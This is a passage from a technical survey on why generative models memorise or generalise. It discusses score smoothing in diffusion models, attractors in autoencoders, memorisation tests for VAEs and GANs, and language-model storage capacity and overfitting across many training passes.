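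The theory predicts when a model with a given restriction will copy, but it doesn't explain why a network would restrict its information. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out biases from the architecture and training, such as a preference for linear functions. It also doesn't include training time, so it can't predict τ_mem.

### Filling in a surface without blurring it

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often model them as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension. A good generator should produce new points on that surface. Blurring the training set fills the gaps between examples, but it also moves points off the surface, which adds visible noise to pictures. Smoothing the score can fill the gaps without this side effect.

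We can see the difference by placing the two training points from the earlier example in a plane, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The data surface is the horizontal line through them. The empirical score at a point (x, y) has two components:

horizontal: (tanh(x/σ²) − x)/σ²

vertical: −y/σ²

To smooth the score, we replace its value at each point by its average over nearby points, chosen symmetrically. The vertical component is a straight-line function of y, so the changes above and below cancel and it stays exactly the same. The sampler therefore still ends on the line. The horizontal component does change, because the steep step in the tanh function becomes a gentle slope. At low noise, averaging evenly over horizontal distances of up to w makes the denoiser's horizontal output x/w for points closer to the centre than w. A path that starts at x = 0.2 then ends in one of three places:

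| Smoothing distance w | Denoiser's output at x = 0.2 | End of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1, a copy |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2, a new point |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0, the midpoint |

With w = 1, the denoiser leaves every point between the training examples where it is, and the sampler fills the interval. The smoothing distance has to match the spacing of the examples, because too little smoothing produces copies of them and too much pulls everything towards the middle.

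*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) proves the general version for flat surfaces. The logarithm of the noisy density is the sum of a term that depends on position along the surface and a term proportional to the squared distance from it. Smoothing changes the second term only by a constant, which disappears when we take the gradient. Smoothing the log-density therefore has the same effect as smoothing only along the surface, even if the method has no information about where the surface is. The paper also extends the idea to curved surfaces.

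Chen found that trained networks fill the gaps between training examples in a similar way with or without an explicit penalty for complexity, including when the data lie on simple curved surfaces. This result connects a general preference for smooth functions to new samples more directly than most of the other theories do.

Neighbouring photographs in the training data are far apart, so the surface may curve a great deal between them, and smoothing may produce unrealistic blends. Small patches may suit the theory better because there are many more of them. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures contain 45 million 3 × 3 patches, each with only 27 values. Smoothing between similar patches could produce plausible new ones where smoothing between whole pictures would not.

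### The surface before the density

A generator can learn the data surface and still get the density on it wrong, producing realistic pictures in the wrong proportions. The surface should be easier to learn, for two reasons. First, a few examples can be enough to determine it. Three points fix a plane, for example, but are far too few to estimate how the data are distributed over it. Second, the surface affects the score much more than the density does at low noise. A noisy point is typically a distance σ from the surface in each perpendicular direction, so the score component pointing back to the surface has a size of about σ/σ² = 1/σ. The component along the surface depends on how quickly the true density changes there, and for a smooth density it doesn't grow as σ falls.

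At σ = 0.01, the two components have sizes of about 100 and 1, so their squares differ by a factor of 10,000. A network that ignored the surface would have a far larger loss than one that ignored the variations in density. Giving low noise levels less weight in the loss doesn't change this ratio, since it reduces both terms by the same factor.

However, the size of the score can't explain why networks learn the surface before they copy training examples. The empirical score also pulls points along the surface towards individual examples, and this pull has a similar size, about 1/σ. But many examples share the direction back to a flat surface, while each example has its own pull along it. In the random-feature theory, the time needed to learn a pattern shared by the whole dataset doesn't depend on n, whereas the time needed to learn the individual patterns is proportional to n. By the same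 reasoning, a network could learn the surface first, though a curved surface has a different perpendicular direction at each point, so nearby examples share less.

Networks do not always learn the data's surface well. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' pictures of discs lie on a five-dimensional curved surface, but the network kept noise in directions that lead off it. The network fell further short of the optimal denoiser at low noise, where the surface should have the largest effect on the score.

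### Whether these are forms of simplicity

Score smoothing is a simplicity bias in the usual sense, because it favours functions that change slowly. Translation equivariance also makes a function simpler, because the same rule applies at every position, so its description is shorter.

Locality is harder to classify as a simplicity bias. It resembles one because it limits how many inputs each output can depend on, but the patch denoiser is not smooth and has no short description. In the black-and-white example, its output is tanh(Sᵤ/σ²), which is as steep in each pixel as the perfect-fit denoiser, and the formula needs every patch of every training picture. A network biased towards local functions, but not towards functions that are smooth or have short descriptions, would still generate new pictures.

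Smoothness describes the harmonic bases better, because the network keeps slow waves and removes fast ones. But these waves vary slowly along the contours of a particular picture and can change abruptly across them, so the relevant smoothness depends on the picture. For the discs, the right denoiser is simpler than the learned one because it keeps fewer components. A bias towards keeping few components would have helped, but the network's actual bias led it to keep more.

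The rearranged faces are a problem for any definition of simplicity that ignores pixel positions, such as low total curvature, gentle slopes or reliance on the covariance. One could instead define simple functions as those that a convolutional network learns easily. This definition accounts for the rearranged faces, but it explains generalisation only if researchers can identify the easily learned functions before training the network.

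## Memorisation and generalisation in GANs, autoencoders and language models

Only one function fits a diffusion model's training objective perfectly, and it copies the training set. A bias towards simple functions can therefore prevent copying only by stopping the network from fitting perfectly. Some other generative networks have objectives that many functions fit perfectly, so for them the bias could determine whether a perfectly fitted network copies its training data.

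### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network f that learns to return its own input. Its training loss is

Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

The identity function, f(x) = x, brings an autoencoder's reconstruction loss to zero, but so does any other function that returns each training example unchanged. The inputs have no added noise, so the loss doesn't constrain f at any other point.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, distinguish fitting the examples from memorising them. The identity function fits any training set, but nobody could recover the examples from it. Recovery is possible if the examples are attractors, which means that applying f again and again to any nearby input leads to the example. This happens if f shrinks small deviations from the example in every direction. (Formally, all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there must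 be below 1 in absolute value.)

An autoencoder trained on the points −1 and +1 has zero loss if it learns either f(x) = x or f(x) = sin(πx/2). The identity leaves an input of 0.2 unchanged. The sine function moves it to 0.31, then to 0.47, and after six applications to 0.999, so it has stored the training points as attractors.

In thousands of dimensions, an arbitrary function that fits an example is very unlikely to shrink deviations from it in every direction. Yet when Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on 500 small photographs until the loss was below 10⁻⁸, all 500 became attractors. They then applied the network repeatedly to 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no other end points. Attractors appeared with every training method and type of hidden unit they tried, as long as the loss became low enough.

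One of these networks could return something close to its input when applied once to a new handwritten digit, but it ended at a training digit when applied repeatedly. Whether an autoencoder seems to generalise therefore depends on how it is used. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) describes a spectrum between these two outcomes, from attractors that coincide with training examples to attractors that are prototypes and also represent new data well.

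A similar test can reveal memorised images in diffusion models, but it has to use partial noise, because full noise erases the image and denoising then gives an unrelated sample. The method in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly adds some noise and removes it. Intermediate amounts of noise uncovered memorised logos and web-page templates, and larger amounts uncovered more complex images.

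### Two simple functions, one training example

Two very simple functions fit a single training example perfectly: the identity, and the constant function that returns the example whatever the input. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks on one handwritten digit to see which function the networks would learn.

| Network | Output for a new image |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | The part of the image that resembles the training digit, plus random noise |
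| Fully connected, six layers | Close to the training digit |
| Convolutional, up to five layers | Close to the new image |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | Something like an outline of the new image |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The training digit |

The shallow convolutional networks learned the identity because they apply the same small filters everywhere, so one picture provides many patches to learn from. More data could change the outcome. After training on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer convolutional network came close to the identity even on pictures that weren't digits, but the fully connected networks did not.

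Both candidate functions have short descriptions, so a general bias towards simplicity doesn't predict these results. A strong bias towards smoothness would favour memorisation here, because the constant function is the smoother of the two. The training process also matters. Deep linear networks tended towards the constant function and one-layer linear networks did not, although both can compute the same functions.

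Theory explains only part of this bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that training an autoencoder on one example makes that example an attractor. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) shows that with several examples the outcome also depends on the norm of the inputs, so the one-example case cannot explain the bias in general.

### Variational autoencoders

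A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an example into a range of likely codes, and a decoder, which turns codes back into data. To generate something new, the VAE decodes a random code. Training raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training examples. If the model has unlimited capacity, the best solution puts all the probability on those examples, so a VAE that fits perfectly would only copy its training data, as would a diffusion model that fits perfectly.

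*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) measures memorisation in models of this kind by leaving examples out:

Mᵢ = log p(xᵢ) when xᵢ is in the training set − log p(xᵢ) when it is not

A score of 3 means that including the example in the training data makes it about 20 times more probable under the model. Retraining for every example would take too long, so the method leaves out a group of examples at a time. Unlike a count of copies, the score can detect memorisation that never appears in a sample.

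In a model that places a bump of probability on each training example, the score of xᵢ depends on how much probability its neighbours' bumps contribute at xᵢ relative to its own. If k neighbours each contribute as much as its own bump does, the score is about ln(1 + 1/k), which is 0.10 for ten neighbours and 0.69 for one. The score grows without limit as the neighbours' contribution approaches zero. This agrees with Merger and Goldt's finding that diffusion models copy isolated images more often.

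*A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reports that a VAE's encoder overfits more readily than its decoder, possibly because the encoder receives the same examples on every pass, while the decoder receives freshly drawn codes. Since generation uses only the decoder, a VAE can overfit noticeably without producing copies of training examples.

### Generative adversarial networks

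In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random codes into samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these from training examples. The generator learns only from the discriminator's outputs. If the discriminator had unlimited capacity, the generator could make its samples indistinguishable from training examples only by reproducing the distribution of the training set, so here too a model that fit perfectly would copy its training data.

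That fit seems difficult to reach. According to *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), Nagarajan and others argued in 2018 that memorising the training data is harder for a generator to learn than producing realistic new data. Like the explanation for diffusion models, this argument concerns what training can easily reach, but it doesn't attribute the difference to a bias towards simple functions.

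*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) describes the usual test for copying, which checks whether generated samples are closer to the training set than held-back examples are. Another common test compares the discriminator's output on training and held-back data. But this measures overfitting in the discriminator, which can recognise training examples even when the generator produces new ones. For GANs trained on genetic sequences, *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (2023) reports no exact copies among at least a million samples, though a copy with one changed letter would not count as exact.

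*Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018) examined what GANs and VAEs generate when they don't copy their training data. Using a method from cognitive psychology, the researchers designed training sets that contained only some combinations of attributes, and counted how many new combinations the models generated. *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations* (2020) summarises the result as an inability to generate unseen combinations. This summary is blunter than the original study, which aimed to characterise when and how models generate them. The 2026 experiment with coloured shapes addressed a similar question for diffusion models, and found that training on more combinations helped them generate the missing ones.

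These studies establish what GANs and VAEs generate. They do not vary a preference for simple functions to see whether it is the cause.

### How a language model can store text and still answer new prompts

An autoregressive language model generates text from left to right. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and its loss is the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens). For every opening in the training set, a model that fits the data perfectly gives each possible next token a probability equal to the fraction of times it followed that opening.

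Suppose a language model's training set consists of two texts, "red apple" and "green pear". A perfectly fitted model starts with "red" half the time and "green" half the time, then always follows "red" with "apple" and "green" with "pear". Without a prompt, it can only copy the training texts. But if a user supplies "blue", the training loss doesn't constrain what comes next, so the model can continue with a sensible noun and still fit the training set perfectly.

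Text prompts are discrete, and most possible prompts never occur in training. Many functions therefore fit the training data perfectly, as in supervised learning, and a bias in the network or its training can determine how the model responds to new prompts. In diffusion models of images, Gaussian noise can produce any input during training, so there aren't many functions that fit perfectly.

Memorisation still does harm when a new document begins like a training document but continues differently. If an opening occurs only once in the training set, a model that fits the set perfectly assigns probability 1 to the continuation found there and 0 to every other. Its loss is then infinite on a held-out text that has the same opening but a different continuation.

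Masked diffusion models of text, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, have many more training inputs than models that predict the next token. A text of L tokens has 2^L masked versions but only L openings, so a 20-token text gives about a million different inputs instead of 20. A masked model that fits its training data perfectly still reproduces the training texts if the sampler reveals one token at a time. But if the training texts are "red apple" and "green pear", in equal numbers, and the sampler reveals both words at once, it chooses them independently and produces "red pear" or "green apple" half the time.

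Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, prove that generating in finer steps raises the probability of reproducing a training text exactly, with autoregressive generation as the limiting case. In their tests with matching prompts, diffusion models leaked much less personal information than autoregressive ones.

### Capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much text an autoregressive model can store. They compared the model with a reference model that had learned the language in general. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of that passage.

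To find the most a model can store, they trained small models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, contains 704 bits. As the training set grew, the amount the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

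The figure varies between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. In each case, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. The models memorised individual passages until the training set exceeded their capacity. With still larger training sets, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. Loss on new text was highest when the dataset was close in size to the model's capacity, another case of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, which produces generalisation.

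They call this change grokking, but it occurs between models trained on different amounts of data, not late in a single training run, so it is not evidence that a model recovers after memorising. It also does not require a preference for simple functions, because a model with too little capacity to memorise all its data benefits from learning shared patterns anyway.

Morris and colleagues also compared how often models could complete training passages and new passages word for word. With enough training data, the two rates were almost equal. A model that completes a training passage exactly may have predicted it well without memorising it, so exact reproduction is weaker evidence of memorisation in text than in photographs.

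Limited capacity largely explains why large language models don't store most of their training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the text. Even if the text could be compressed tenfold, only about 1/200 of it would fit.

### Many passes over the same text

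Developers have usually trained language models on each text only once or a few times. As new text runs short, researchers have begun to test much longer training on small collections. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) used 200 million tokens and models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At about 5 bits per token, that text contains roughly 1 billion bits. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, the largest model could store 5 billion bits, so limited capacity can't prevent it from memorising the text.

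Three other experiments show when the loss on held-out text stops improving. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025) trained 100 diffusion and 100 autoregressive models for up to 800 passes through the training data. Gao, Luo and colleagues (*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, 2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, 2026) studied only autoregressive models.

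| Experiment | Different tokens | Best pass, autoregressive | Best pass, masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 100 million | 50 | 500, with no overfitting seen |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 billion | about 28 | still improving at 120 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 100 million | 9 to 14 | not tested |

Prabhudesai and colleagues' figures are for the best combination of model size and number of passes, which partly explains why their autoregressive models kept improving for longer. Training past the best point can make a model much worse. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an autoregressive model did best after 16 passes, but after 100 it did much worse than a model trained for a single pass.

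Two patterns seen in image models also appear in language models. Yang and colleagues found that the best number of passes was nearly the same for collections that differed tenfold in size, so the number of training steps before overfitting grew roughly in proportion to n. Larger models also overfitted sooner. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

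The number of passes is not the whole story. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text several times in a row gave a much higher loss than spreading out the repeats. They also measured what a repeated token is worth. On a second pass, it was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about

2.7 (D/p)^0.24 passes

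where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300.

Diffusion models of text also overfit, but later. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained some for up to 1,000 passes over the data and found that the loss on held-out text began to rise when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough. Favero and colleagues had already shown, using a masked text model, that such models eventually copy their training data.

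### Accuracy turns later than loss

A rising loss on held-back text does not always mean that a model has become less useful. Ni and colleagues followed an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. After it began to overfit, its loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions rose, but its loss on the wrong answers rose faster. If the two losses go from 2.0 and 2.4 to 2.5 and 3.2, for example, the model predicts the correct answer less well, but the gap between the losses widens from 0.4 to 0.7, so its accuracy can keep improving.

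The improvement doesn't last for ever. In Gao and colleagues' autoregressive model, loss on held-back data began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and accuracy on two standard tests began to fall after about 30,000 steps, or 84 passes over the training data. In their longest accuracy test, Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model for 480 passes over 1 billion tokens, and its accuracy had not levelled off by the end. It chose the right continuation of a scene in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for an autoregressive model.

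This result is the closest these experiments come to generalisation beyond overfitting. It resembles Kaiser and Kollmann's finding that diffusion models can overfit their training objective without producing worse images. Accuracy kept rising when the loss turned upward, so this isn't recovery after memorisation, in which accuracy would first fall and then return. The experiments measured loss and accuracy, which don't show whether the models had begun to reproduce training passages.

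### What delays the overfitting

Masked diffusion gives the network a new version of each text on every pass, and researchers disagree about why this helps. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the many orders in which the model learns to predict tokens. When they trained autoregressive models on 16 different token orders, their loss after 100 passes came close to a diffusion model's. Randomly hiding input tokens did not help in their tests, but Gao and colleagues found that it gave an autoregressive model nearly all the benefit of diffusion. Ni and colleagues found a partial benefit.

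Other changes to training work at least as well. Gao and colleagues compared average accuracy on six tests:

| Training method | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Standard autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, dropout | 51.3 |

Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which explicitly biases the network toward functions with small weights. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With the usual settings, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, but with well-chosen weight decay, larger models were always better.

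Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, applied strong weight decay to both autoregressive and diffusion language models. The autoregressive loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion loss from 3.60 to 3.48. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the final difference doesn't establish which model is better. But most of diffusion's earlier advantage seems to have come from comparing it with poorly regularised autoregressive models.

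These results are the most direct evidence that a preference for one kind of simple function helps language models generalise, because Gao and colleagues strengthened that preference while keeping the data the same. They also indicate that any preference the networks have without this change is too weak to prevent overfitting over many passes through the data.

Averaging the predictions of several models helps as well. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, four models trained separately on the same text had a lower loss together than one model of twice the width, for the same amount of computation. Their theory, for random-feature regression at the point where the numbers of parameters and examples are equal, gives the squared error of E averaged models as

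C + (S − C)/E

Here S is the average squared error of one model, and C is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. Late in training S keeps growing while C stays bounded, so the growing part of the error differs between models and averaging reduces it. Averaging would not help diffusion networks that fitted their training set perfectly, because they would all have learned the same copying function.
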